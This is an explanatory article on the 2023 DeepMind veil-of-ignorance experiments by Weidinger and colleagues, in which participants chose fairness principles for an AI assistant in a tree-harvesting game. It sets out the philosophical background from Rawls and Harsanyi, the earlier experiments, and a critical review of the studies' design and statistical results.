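# Choosing principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance: the 2023 DeepMind experiments by Weidinger and colleagues

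## From Rawls's thought experiment to a proposal for AI

In April 2023, eight researchers from the AI company DeepMind and the University of Oxford published five online experiments on how people choose rules for an AI system. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had 2,508 participants pick a rule for an AI assistant in a tree-harvesting game. Some chose behind a "veil of ignorance", before they knew whether their own position in the game was good or bad. In four of the five experiments, these participants more often told the assistant to help the worst-off players. The study attracts discussion because developers have to build some values into AI systems, the people affected disagree about values, and choosing behind a veil of ignorance is an old proposal for making such a choice fair.

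### Rawls and the original position

The American philosopher John Rawls named the veil of ignorance in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined a meeting, which he called the original position, where parties agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society. The parties know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, sex, ethnicity, talents or even their own idea of a good life. Each wants to do well, but none can choose rules that favour their own position. Someone who may turn out rich or poor, for example, has no reason to insist on a tax system that suits the rich. Rawls concluded that whatever the parties agree on in these conditions is fair, because the procedure gives nobody an advantage.

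He expected them to agree on two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Philosophers call the last requirement the difference principle.

Rawls's case for it draws on maximin, a rule from decision theory that tells a person to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin would be far too cautious for daily life, and Rawls did not recommend it for that. He thought it reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for assigning probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would risk something intolerable by choosing otherwise. He argued that the original position meets these conditions. The parties have no idea how likely they are to be born poor,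 they are choosing for a whole life, and a society that aims only at the greatest total welfare might sacrifice some people's freedom to make the majority more comfortable.

Rawls's parties do not know how many people in their society are rich and how many are poor, so they cannot estimate their own odds of being either. If they could, it would be much harder to explain why they should look only at the worst case.

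### Harsanyi's lottery

The economist John Harsanyi gave them odds. In papers of 1953 and 1955, well before Rawls's book, he described an impartial judge of societies as someone with an equal chance of being any of the people in them. Such a person faces a lottery, and the standard theory of rational choice ranks lotteries by expected utility: the utility of each outcome (a number for how good it is for the person), multiplied by its probability and summed. With *n* people whose utilities are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the expected utility is

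(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

which is the average utility of the society. A self-interested person behind Harsanyi's veil therefore chooses as a utilitarian would, and prefers the society with the highest average. When Rawls's book appeared, Harsanyi attacked maximin directly. Anyone who took it seriously, he wrote in 1975, could never cross a street, since a car might hit them.

Utility is different from income or the number of trees harvested. In an invented example that illustrates the difference, four people start with harvests of 2, 4, 8 and 10 trees, and an assistant can follow one of two rules. Rule A adds 6 trees to each of the top two harvests. Rule B adds 3 trees to each of the bottom two.

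| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Rule A | 2 | 4 | 14 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Rule B | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.3 |

A maximin chooser compares the minimums, 2 and 5, and picks B. A risk-neutral chooser, who values every extra tree equally, compares the averages, 9 and 7.5, and picks A. A chooser with logarithmic utility values each doubling of the harvest equally, so going from 2 trees to 4 is worth as much as going from 8 to 16. With equal odds on the four positions, this person ranks the rules by their geometric means (the fourth root of the four harvests multiplied together) and also picks B, but still follows Harsanyi's reasoning, because they are maximizing expected utility and dislike risk.

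Somebody who picks B may therefore be reasoning as Rawls expected, insuring against a bad draw, or caring about the other three players, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. Raising the stakes would help to distinguish the first two. If rule A added 12 trees to each of the top two harvests, its geometric mean would rise to about 7.7 and the logarithmic chooser would switch to A, while the maximin chooser would stay with B however large the bonus grew. This is why economists often describe maximin as infinite risk aversion. A chooser with square-root utility, who dislikes risk less than the logarithmic chooser, would pick A even at the original stakes.

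Short accounts of the dispute tend to blur the difference between utility and return. Weidinger and colleagues, for instance, summarize Harsanyi as predicting that people behind the veil would maximize overall return. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to return. Harsanyi's theorem concerns average utility, and it allows a good deal of help to the worst-off whenever an extra tree means more to a person who has few.

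The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a view between these two in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017). She starts from the original position, adds a principle about how much risk a person may take, and concludes that everyone's interests matter but those of the worse-off matter more. Maximin, by contrast, gives weight only to the worst-off.

### What people chose in the laboratory

Rawls's argument was about idealized parties, so no experiment with students can refute it. But he also made claims that were close to predictions, and psychologists, political scientists and economists began testing them in the 1970s.

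Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tried to reproduce the original position as closely as a laboratory allows. They gave groups of participants a list of principles for distributing income and asked each group to agree unanimously on one, without knowing what income each member would receive. The groups could maximize the lowest income, maximize the average income, or maximize the average while either guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. Rawls had predicted that everyone would agree to maximize the lowest income. The experimenters expected people to balance several values and to consider how much each person gained or lost, as well as how the worst-off person fared.

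The groups did reach agreement, as Rawls had predicted. They overwhelmingly chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing a minimum income. No group chose to maximize the lowest income, and in a companion paper from the same year, on undergraduates at American universities, fewer than 5% of participants preferred that principle.

Rawls had anticipated this kind of mixture and called it "intuitionistic" because people who adopt it have to decide by intuition how high the floor should be. The invented example shows the problem. A group that insists on a floor of 4 trees must choose rule B, and a group content with a floor of 2 will choose rule A, so the principle can't settle the choice until someone sets the floor. Rawls later softened his position. In the introduction he wrote in 1995 for the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, he still thought the difference principle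 the most reasonable option, but he counted among the reasonable alternatives a principle very close to the one the groups had picked, which improves general well-being while guaranteeing everyone an adequate minimum.

Their choices did not show whether they wanted the floor out of concern for others or as insurance for themselves. The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch designed an experiment to separate the two motives and published it as *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010). The working paper of the same title (Hörisch, 2008) describes the design in full and reports the results separately for men and women.

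The experiment ran at the University of Mannheim in November 2005 with 167 students. The first of two roles started with 12 points, worth a euro each, and the second with none. Each student decided how many points to transfer from the first role to the second, and every transferred point lost half its value. Transferring 4 points left the first role with 8 and the second with 2, while an equal split required transferring 8 and left each with 4. Because transfers reduced the total, a risk-neutral person who cared only about their own payoff would transfer nothing.

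Students made this decision in different forms. In the dictator game they knew they held the first role. In the veil treatment they decided before a random draw gave them one role and a real partner the other. The risk treatment was the same as the veil treatment, including the odds, except that there was no partner, so the points for the unassigned role went to nobody. Any difference in choices between these two treatments must therefore come from the presence of another person.

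Students who knew their role gave up 1.61 points on average, while those behind the veil gave up 3.48, a large and statistically significant increase. But students deciding alone, under risk, already gave up 3.07. Across the whole sample, a gap at least as large as this 0.41-point difference would turn up by chance about one time in five if the partner made no difference (*p* = .203). A more sensitive test, which compares each of the 131 students who took part in both treatments with themselves, does find a statistically significant gap (*p* = .037). The gap comes from the women, who gave up 5.00 points behind the veil and 3.69 alone, while the men's averages, 2.81 and 2.72, hardly differed.

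Later authors have tended to cite the experiment for its positive finding. Weidinger and colleagues report that participants gave the worst-off more priority when the decision also affected other people. The within-person comparison supports this, though the average student made most of the sacrifice they made behind the veil even when the decision affected only them. The safest reading is that insurance against ending up badly off explains much of the sacrifice, and that concern for others adds something for some people.

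Few of the students behaved as maximin requires. Behind the veil, 13.7% chose the equal split, while 27.5% left all 12 points with the first role. Of the students who chose equality, fourteen had not fully insured themselves when they decided alone, and three had. Infinite risk aversion cannot explain the choice of those fourteen. Hörisch takes this as evidence that a person with any attitude to risk can arrive at the difference principle, provided that they care enough about equality for its own sake.

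Her survey of other experiments shows that support for maximin depends a lot on the set-up, so no single figure for what people choose behind the veil is very reliable. In two studies where people chose between societies with different incomes, about 20% acted consistently with maximin. In a 1979 study that asked people to divide three dollars between a high and a low scorer on a skill test, 52% of those behind a veil acted consistently with maximin, compared with 13% of those who knew their own score. In a 1993 study with no money at stake, the share was between 65% and 83%.

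### Dilemmas of life and death

The psychologists Karen Huang and Joshua Greene and the negotiation scholar Max Bazerman applied the veil to questions other than income, using it as an exercise to complete before making a moral judgment. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants, four of them with hypotheses registered in advance. One case was the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person off a bridge into its path. Most people object to pushing. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six and said what they would want, purely for their own sake. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving, compared with one in six otherwise. They then judged the ordinary version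 of the dilemma, in which they are none of the six. They were more likely to approve of pushing than the control group, which judged only the ordinary version.

Huang and colleagues found the same shift in a medical dilemma and in a real donation decision. In an interview for Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), Huang said that participants in the donation study could send $200 to an American or an Indian charity that treats blindness. Those in the veil group, who imagined a one-in-three chance of being an American beneficiary and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian one, were more likely to send the money to India.

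One further case concerned AI, or at least an autonomous machine. A self-driving car is heading for nine pedestrians and can save them only by swerving into a wall, which would kill its passenger. Participants in the veil group imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of the pedestrians. For this case, in an experiment with 735 people, the researchers used a better control. The comparison group imagined the reverse odds, nine in ten for the passenger, so they also had to handle probabilities and put themselves in other people's places, but without an equal chance of being each person. The veil group still gave more utilitarian answers about how manufacturers should program the car, which is good evidence that impartiality, and not just mental effort, affected their answers.

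Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, also found that the veil affected moral judgments about autonomous vehicles, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received the information, so it may be somewhat fragile.

These results appear to contradict the laboratory work on income, where the veil moved people towards equality, largely because the tasks differ. In the footbridge and car dilemmas, somebody dies whatever one chooses, so the worst outcome is always the same. Maximin therefore cannot favour either choice, and only the number of deaths is left to compare. The experimenters also gave participants equal odds and told them to think of their own interest, which matches Harsanyi's premises exactly. Greene, Huang and Bazerman (2022), in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings lend further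 support to consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their results. A follower of Rawls could fairly reply that the experimenters had supplied the probabilities. The experiments are more persuasive as evidence that a brief exercise in impartial thinking can change a moral judgment made immediately afterwards.

### Gabriel's proposal for AI

Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind philosopher who later co-authored the 2023 study, brought the veil of ignorance into the debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act according to human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides this problem into the technical question of how to build values into a machine reliably and the normative question of which values to build in.

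Gabriel doubts that engineers can cleanly separate the technical work from the choice of values, finishing the first and adding the second later. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one producing the most happiness overall, has the same structure. It is harder to express in such a system rights that no gain in the total may override, or theories that require only that everyone has enough. The choice of training method could thus favour one kind of morality before anyone has discussed which kind to use.

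He also does not think developers can avoid the question by having the machine learn values from human behaviour. Someone must still decide whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to leave out people who act cruelly. Even a very large record of human behaviour does not establish what anyone ought to do, because the people in it may be mistaken.

The developer must therefore choose principles for a public that disagrees about them. Gabriel argues that the developer should look for principles that people can accept on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than try to find the true moral theory and install it. Even a developer who had found the true theory would be imposing it on people with other convictions. In his view, finding principles that people can accept requires a fair way of choosing them.

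Gabriel compares three ways to choose principles for AI. The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for principles that people with different religions and philosophies all endorse, each for their own reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. The second is to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, which would aggregate the views people actually hold, for instance by voting. The third is to consider which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were or what they believed. This method does not depend on finding agreement or counting people's current opinions. Gabriel expects people in that position to want protection from harm and to care about how the technology would affect the worst-off.

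The proposal is to choose principles for AI, whereas much earlier work on machine ethics collected people's judgments about particular cases. The best-known example, the Moral Machine project, used large online surveys to gather opinions on whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in a crash. Weidinger and colleagues prefer principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than a large dataset of judgments, and because a principle can specify how to combine values that would otherwise conflict from one case to the next.

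Gabriel reasoned about what people would choose without asking them. Among earlier experimenters, Huang and colleagues had come closest to asking people, but their participants judged how a car should behave in one kind of collision and had nothing to gain or lose by the answer.

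## How the five studies were designed

Each participant chose a principle for the AI assistant. The choice affected the bonus they could expect and, as far as most of them knew, the bonuses of three other people. Study 1 used the basic procedure, and the later studies repeated it with more people or with one change.

### One session of study 1

The researchers recruited 239 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in online research for pay. All lived in the UK, spoke fluent English and had completed at least 200 earlier studies, with an approval rate of 95% or more. A session took about eleven minutes.

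Participants read that they would harvest trees in a group of four people, with help from "an AI". The other three players were bots. Each player had their own field, and the fields ranged from sparse to dense, so a player's harvest depended heavily on which field they got. The AI would add trees to some harvests. A participant's bonus rose with every tree from their field, whoever had collected it.

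Each participant was then told that they had been randomly picked to choose the assistant's principle for the whole group, and that the other players would never find out who had chosen it. This anonymity removed one selfish reason to be generous, wanting to look good to the others.

Participants chose between two principles. The prioritarian principle was "Collect trees for the players who are most disadvantaged", with the qualification "at the start of the round". The maximization principle was "Collect as many trees as possible". A bar chart showed how each principle would affect the four harvests. The assistant could collect more trees in a dense field than in a sparse one, so under the maximization principle it helped players who were already doing well.

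Participants answered two questions that tested whether they could match the principles to examples of how the assistant would divide its help, and they earned £0.25 for each correct answer. Thirty people got at least one wrong, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Everyone took this test before the procedures for the two conditions differed, so the exclusions should not have biased the comparison.

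Participants in the control condition learned which field they had before choosing a principle, while those in the veil condition learned it afterwards. Everyone then saw a bar chart of the round's result, which showed the assistant's contribution to each harvest and had an arrow pointing to the participant's own harvest. In study 1, the round consisted only of the description and the chart, so participants did not steer a character or cut down trees.

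Participants then answered an open question, "Why did you choose this principle?" Two people who did not know which condition each answer came from marked whether it mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third settled their disagreements. The question didn't mention fairness, so participants who brought it up did so unprompted.

The researchers then assigned each participant a random field and asked which principle they would choose if they played another round there. They call choosing the same principle again reflective endorsement. They were most interested in participants with a motivation to change, whose first choice had brought them the assistant's help but would not in the new field. For example, someone might choose the prioritarian principle, turn out to have a sparse field, and then imagine playing on a dense one. The second round was hypothetical, so participants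 lost nothing by choosing the same principle again.

The session ended with questionnaires on attitudes to risk, political views, age and gender. The researchers then explained the deception and paid everyone the full harvesting bonus of £1.50, whatever they had chosen, so that nobody lost money by being generous to bots.

### What the other studies changed

| Study | What changed | Recruited | Analysed | Preregistered |
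|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic procedure | 239 | 209 | No |
| 2 | Much larger sample | 890 | 776 | Yes |
| 3 | Participants played the game in real time | 891 | 707 | Yes |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 213 | No |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | 196 | No |

Preregistering a study means filing its plan publicly before collecting the data, which makes it harder to keep adjusting the analysis until it produces a finding. The researchers departed from their plan for Study 2 in one respect, recruiting more people than they had announced, after revising their estimate of how many they needed to answer the second-round question.

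For study 3, Weidinger and colleagues built the game in DeepMind Lab2D, software for making two-dimensional game worlds for AI research. Participants used the keyboard to move a blue figure around a field for 60 seconds, harvesting trees that grew back after five seconds. Red figures, supposedly other people, worked in the other fields. A beige figure, the assistant, could cross between fields. Participants learned the principles from 50-second videos of the assistant at work instead of bar charts, so they had to judge by eye who benefited.

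Having participants actually play the game made the second-round question harder to interpret. A quick player on a poor field could harvest more than a slow one on a better field, and someone on a dense field could come last and reasonably think of themselves as the most disadvantaged. The researchers excluded 421 of the 707 participants from the analysis of this question only, because their harvests did not fit the expected order.

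Study 4 dropped the pretence that the other players were real people. Participants knew that no one else could gain or lose by their choice, as in the risk treatment of Hörisch's experiment. The fields and the bonus were the same as in study 1. The study also addresses the possibility that participants who had already taken part in 200 studies had guessed that the other players weren't real.

Study 5 tested the effect of the wording, which was somewhat lopsided in the other studies. "Most disadvantaged" draws attention to people in need, while "as many trees as possible" leaves out that the trees would go to the players with the best fields. Study 5 used neutral labels, so participants had only the bar charts to guide their choice.

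### What different motives predict

In the control condition, a selfish participant's choice depends only on their field. Those with sparse fields would choose the prioritarian principle and those with dense fields would choose maximization, so a purely selfish control group would split about evenly. Behind the veil, a selfish participant's choice depends on their attitude to risk. The table gives the predicted choice for several kinds of participant, assuming that those behind the veil think each field is equally likely.

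| Motive | Control, sparse field | Control, dense field | Veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, risk-neutral | Prioritarian | Maximization | Maximization |
| Self-interest, strongly risk-averse | Prioritarian | Maximization | Prioritarian |
| Largest harvest for the group | Maximization | Maximization | Maximization |
| Strong concern for fairness | Prioritarian | Prioritarian | Prioritarian |
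| Concern for fairness that yields to self-interest | Prioritarian | Maximization | Prioritarian |

The second and last rows are identical because a cautious egoist and a person who is fair only when they lose nothing by it make the same choice in every position. A higher share of prioritarian choices behind the veil could therefore come from either. How cautious an egoist must be to choose the prioritarian principle behind the veil depends on the harvests. In the previous section's invented example, where rule A stands for maximization and rule B for the prioritarian principle, a mildly risk-averse chooser still picked A.

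The other measures are meant to separate the two motives. If people choose out of caution, their answers to the risk questionnaire should predict their choice, and using bots as the other players in study 4 should make little difference. If they choose out of fairness, they should mention fairness when they explain their choice, and the veil should have less effect when only bots stand to gain.

The second round is less informative than it seems. Self-interested people should be more likely than people strongly committed to fairness to switch principles when the new field gives them a selfish reason to. But the two conditions don't provide comparable groups for testing this. Control participants have a selfish reason to switch only if they first knowingly chose the principle that helped them, so the comparison excludes those who chose against their own interest. Behind the veil, it was luck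 whether a choice helped the chooser, so selfish and unselfish people are equally likely to be included. Veil participants could therefore keep their principles more often even if the veil had changed nobody's attitude.

### Two principles to choose from

Participants could not choose a guaranteed minimum with maximization above it, which groups in Frohlich and colleagues' experiments had favoured, or have the assistant divide its help equally. Anyone who wanted either of these had to pick whichever of the two extremes offered seemed closer, and the data do not show how many people did so. A majority for the prioritarian principle therefore shows only that most participants preferred it to maximization.

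Weidinger and colleagues accept the point and propose testing more principles, including hybrids that guarantee a return for the worst-off and equality rules such as "spend equal time assisting everyone". The floor principle would be a serious competitor. It won when Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the income experiment with groups of AI agents instead of people, though that is weak evidence about what people would choose.

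The name "prioritarian" can also mislead. In philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a prioritarian ranks outcomes by the sum

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ)

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the levels of well-being of *n* people over their whole lives, and *g* is a function that always rises but flattens out as it does. A gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, but a large enough gain to a better-off person can still outweigh it.

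The entry retells a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, with numbers from Derek Parfit. A parent of two children must choose between the city, where the sick child can get treatment, and a suburb that suits the healthy child. In the city the healthy child's well-being is 20 and the sick child's is 10. In the suburb they are 25 and 9. A utilitarian adds these up and picks the suburb, 34 to 30. A prioritarian who uses the logarithm for *g* also picks the suburb, but one who uses −1/*w*, which flattens faster, narrowly picks the city. Of these rules, only leximin, which puts the worst-off child first, picks the city however much the healthy child would gain from the suburb.

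The study's principle is of this stricter kind, since it sends the assistant to the disadvantaged players no matter how many more trees it could collect elsewhere. In study 3 the assistant helped the players in both of the sparser fields, not just the worst one, so the principle isn't quite maximin. A prioritarian in the philosophers' sense could choose maximization in this game if the players in the dense fields gained enough from it. The "worst-off" players were worst off only in trees, and the one with the sparsest field might have been the richest of the four in real life.

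### What the veil hid

Participants in the veil condition lacked only one fact, the density of their field. They knew their own politics, religion and income, and in study 3 they had also practised the game in a tutorial and had some idea of how good they were at it. Rawls's veil hides far more, including even the parties' historical circumstances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* notes.

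This is a significant gap, because Gabriel's case for using the veil started from people's disagreements about values. Hiding someone's field removes a conflict of interest between players with good and bad fields, but it doesn't directly address a disagreement between a participant who thinks the total matters most and one who thinks need comes first, since both keep their convictions behind the veil. The studies come closest to addressing this with their questionnaire on politics. If conservatives and liberals behind the veil chose much the same principle, that would be some evidence that hiding a person's position can be enough to produce agreement, at least on a question as small as this one.

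Participants also weren't ignorant of the odds, as Rawls's argument for maximin requires. They saw four fields and would end up on one of them, so whatever the instructions told them about the draw, the obvious guess was a one-in-four chance of each, which was correct. This makes the game closer to Harsanyi's lottery. Rawls's argument also requires that some outcomes be intolerable, and none were in this game, since the whole harvesting bonus was £1.50. So even if people who helped the worst-off in this game reached Rawls's conclusion, they can't have reached it by his argument.

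Participants also chose alone, for one round, within a few minutes and without hearing anyone else's view. Rawls's parties, by contrast, make an agreement that binds their society permanently. The groups studied by Frohlich and colleagues came closer to that because they decided together.

### Who took part, and what they decided about

All the participants lived in the UK, and experienced survey-takers may also differ from their neighbours. Random assignment makes the comparison between the veil and control conditions fair within this sample, but it doesn't ensure that the same share of people in Lagos, Seoul or the rest of Britain would choose the same way. Weidinger and Gabriel, in an interview with Nautilus, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), called the work a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants, and said that experiments like theirs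 could not replace democratic ways of choosing principles. They and McKee, in a joint statement quoted in Dolan's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the "veil of ignorance"* (2023), noted that earlier veil experiments had run in India, Sweden and the United States, and hoped that others would repeat theirs across regions and cultures. In the paper, Weidinger and colleagues are fairly optimistic that their findings would hold elsewhere, because veil experiments on other subjects have given similar results in different countries.

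The task was also a narrow test of choosing principles for AI. No AI system made decisions during any session. In study 3, the assistant followed one of four prepared routes for each principle, and in the other studies its work appeared only as bars on a chart. None of the five studies had a comparison group in which the help came from a person or a government grant, so they cannot show whether it mattered to participants that the helper was an AI. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary the assistant's abilities and whether one of the players owns it.

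Participants could also see exactly who would gain from each principle. Gabriel and McKee acknowledge in *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023) that this was an unusually clear case, and that real systems often follow many rules with complex side effects. A person choosing among such rules might not know which would help the worst-off, with or without a veil.

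## What the studies found, and how strong the evidence is

Weidinger and colleagues compared participants in the veil and control conditions on three outcomes: which principle they chose, whether they stood by it when it no longer benefited them, and whether they mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds in the veil condition divided by the odds in the control condition, so 1 means no difference. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of values compatible with the data. Where the table gives only a *p* value, the difference was not statistically significant.

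| Study | Chose the prioritarian principle | Kept their principle despite a motivation to change | Mentioned fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 8.6 (2.3 to 34.0) | 2.2 (1.2 to 3.8) |
| 2 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 3.8 (1.9 to 7.7) | 2.3 (1.7 to 3.1) |
| 3 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 3.3 (1.1 to 10.5) | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.7) |
| 4 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | *p* = .21 | *p* = .06 |
| 5 | *p* = .21 | *p* = .10 | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.7) |

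The researchers ran many tests, which makes it more likely that some result will look significant by chance, so they adjusted their *p* values upwards. The effect on choice in study 4 was only just significant after the adjustment (*p* = .049).

### Choosing a principle

Odds ratios tend to sound larger than the differences they describe. If half of a control group chooses the prioritarian principle, the odds of choosing it are 1 to 1. Study 2's odds ratio of 2.6 raises those odds to 2.6 to 1, which means 72% choose it (2.6 out of every 3.6 people). From the same 50% starting point, study 3's ratio gives 69%, study 4's 82% and study 1's 90%. If only a quarter of the control group chooses the principle, a ratio of 2.6 raises the share to 46%.

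Studies 1 and 2 used the same procedure but got very different ratios. Study 2 had almost four times as many participants, and study 1's interval is wide: from a 50% baseline, it covers 73% to 97%. The two intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects, because a modest estimate from a small sample often isn't significant. Studies 2 and 3 were large and preregistered, and they agree with each other, so their ratios of 2 to 3 are the better guide to the size of the effect.

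These percentages are only illustrations. The researchers' statistical model also accounted for which field a participant had, because the field strongly affects the choice in the control condition. The odds ratio may therefore compare veil participants with control participants on one particular field or with an average across fields, depending on how the researchers coded the fields. The article does not specify the coding or give the percentage choosing each principle in each condition, but it reports that a majority behind the veil chose the prioritarian one.

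Other figures in the article allow a rough estimate of how many control participants in study 2 chose the principle that helped them. Of these participants, 166 had a motivation to change, meaning that their first choice had helped them but would not help them on their new field. Since the new field was random, about twice as many, 332, must have first chosen the principle that helped them. If half of the 776 participants were in the control condition, that is 86% of the group, and the other 14% chose against their own interest. Between 36% and 64% of the group chose the prioritarian principle, depending on which fields that 14% had. These inferences from the published numbers suggest that most people who knew their position chose the principle that helped them.

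Gabriel and McKee illustrated DeepMind's announcement with a chart that shows a larger difference. In its written description, the likelihood of choosing the prioritarian principle is almost 0.75 behind the veil and almost 0.25 in the control condition, although the second bar is also described as about half the first. (0.75 and 0.25 would give an odds ratio of 9, so the chart probably shows study 1, which had the largest effect and one of the smallest samples.)

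The effect is in the same direction as in much of the earlier research. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), an economic experiment on social preferences, reviews studies comparing decisions made before and after people learn their roles. When the decisions differ, those made beforehand tend to be more generous, though other studies find mixed effects or none.

### The study without descriptions

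In study 5, where participants saw bar charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil made no statistically significant difference to their choice. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may do less moral reasoning when they have no verbal description of the principles. Another possibility is that the phrase "most disadvantaged" hinted at the right answer in the other studies. Participants in both conditions read it, so it can't have produced a difference between them by itself, but people behind the veil, who don't know what they stand to gain, may respond more readily to a moral cue. Confusion about the charts is a less likely explanation, because about 17% of recruits failed the comprehension test in study 5, compared with 16% in study 4, where the veil did have a significant effect.

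All these explanations assume that the veil worked less well in study 5, but the result does not establish that. A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a substantial one. A rough calculation from study 2's confidence interval suggests that, with 196 participants, a true odds ratio of 2.6 would have reached significance only about 40% of the time, even before the correction for multiple tests. This assumes that study 5 was as precise for its size as study 2. To show that wording matters, the researchers would need to compare the effect sizes in studies 1 and 5 directly, and the article reports no such comparison.

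Two popular accounts leave the result out. Dolan told PsyPost readers that the effect was consistent across all five studies, which is wrong. Gabriel and McKee, who had worked on the experiments, wrote that people behind the veil preferred to help the disadvantaged "across all five different variations of the game". That may be literally true, since it describes what veil participants preferred without comparing them with the control group. But most readers would take it to mean that the veil changed people's choices in all five studies.

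### Standing by the choice

In studies 1, 2 and 3, participants who had a motivation to change their principle were more likely to keep it if they had first chosen it behind the veil.

Study 2 had enough participants to examine the two principles separately, and the effect appeared only for the prioritarian one. Among people who had chosen that principle, 66% of those behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% in the control condition. Among those who had chosen maximization, 29% behind the veil and 33% in the control condition kept it. The veil's effect differed significantly between the two principles (*p* = .002). So the veil did not make people more likely to keep their choices in general, since that would have shown up among the maximizers too.

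This comparison leaves out control participants who first chose against their own interest, which biases it in the veil's favour, but the study 2 figures suggest that the bias doesn't explain the whole difference. Suppose that 100 people in each condition start on a sparse field and then imagine a dense one, and that we count all of them, whatever they first chose. In the control condition, even if all 100 had first chosen the prioritarian principle, only 30 would keep it. Behind the veil, if 60 had first chosen it, about 40 would keep it. The 60 is an assumption, and if only a very thin majority had chosen the principle behind the veil, about 33 would keep it, barely more than the 30 in the control condition.

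A wish to appear consistent may also have influenced participants' answers. They had just typed their reasons for the first choice before being asked about a second round. Someone who has written that a principle is fair to everyone will find it awkward to abandon it on the next screen, while someone who wrote that it earned them more trees can switch without contradicting themselves. The second round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by staying consistent.

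These figures come from small groups. Only 27 people behind the veil faced a motivation to change in study 1, and only 96 did in study 2. In study 3, excluding 421 participants from this analysis left 286, of whom perhaps 36 were behind the veil and faced a motivation to change. The lower end of study 3's confidence interval, 1.1, is barely above no effect.

Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in studies 4 and 5. They argue that people felt less committed to their choice when the other players were bots or the principles had no description. Both studies were about as small as study 1, so they could easily have missed an effect of the size found in study 2.

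The researchers also tested whether fairness explains why people kept their chosen principle. Among veil participants with a motivation to change, the odds of keeping it were 7.6, 4.8 and 3.3 times as high in studies 1, 2 and 3 for those who had mentioned fairness as for those who had not. But people who mention fairness mostly choose the prioritarian principle, and study 2 showed that prioritarian choices were the ones that lasted behind the veil. The analysis therefore cannot separate the effect of thinking about fairness from the effect of choosing that principle. The analysis also lists 78 people for study 3, about twice as many as should have remained after the exclusions, so it may have included participants whom the main analysis left out.

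### Fairness or caution

Someone who helps the worst-off from behind a veil may be acting out of fairness or just insuring themselves against getting a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness matters more. In studies 1, 2, 3 and 5, participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than those who knew their position. The researchers say in their discussion that this held in all the studies, but the difference in study 4 was not statistically significant. Study 5 is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because the veil increased talk of fairness without detectably changing what people chose. Either thinking about fairness doesn't reliably lead people to help the worst-off, or the study was too small to detect a real change in their choices.

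The main evidence for the fairness account is a comparison of how well different things predict a veil participant's choice. It uses Nagelkerke's *R*², a measure of how much a predictor improves on guessing. The simplest model gives every participant the same probability of choosing the prioritarian principle. A second model adjusts the probability according to a predictor, such as whether the person mentioned fairness. If *g*₀ and *g*₁ are the geometric means of the probabilities that the two models gave to the choices people actually made, then

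*R*² = (1 − (*g*₀ / *g*₁)²) / (1 − *g*₀²)

*R*² is 0% if the predictor does not help and 100% if it predicts every choice with certainty. In study 1, *R*² was 51.2% for talk of fairness, 6.5% for attitudes to risk, and 2.5% and 1.0% for two measures of political orientation. If choices were evenly split, so that *g*₀ is 0.50, an *R*² of 51.2% would correspond to a *g*₁ of about 0.64, and an *R*² of 6.5% to about 0.51. Talk of fairness was therefore a much better predictor than attitudes to risk, but the 51.2% does not mean that fairness caused half of the choices.

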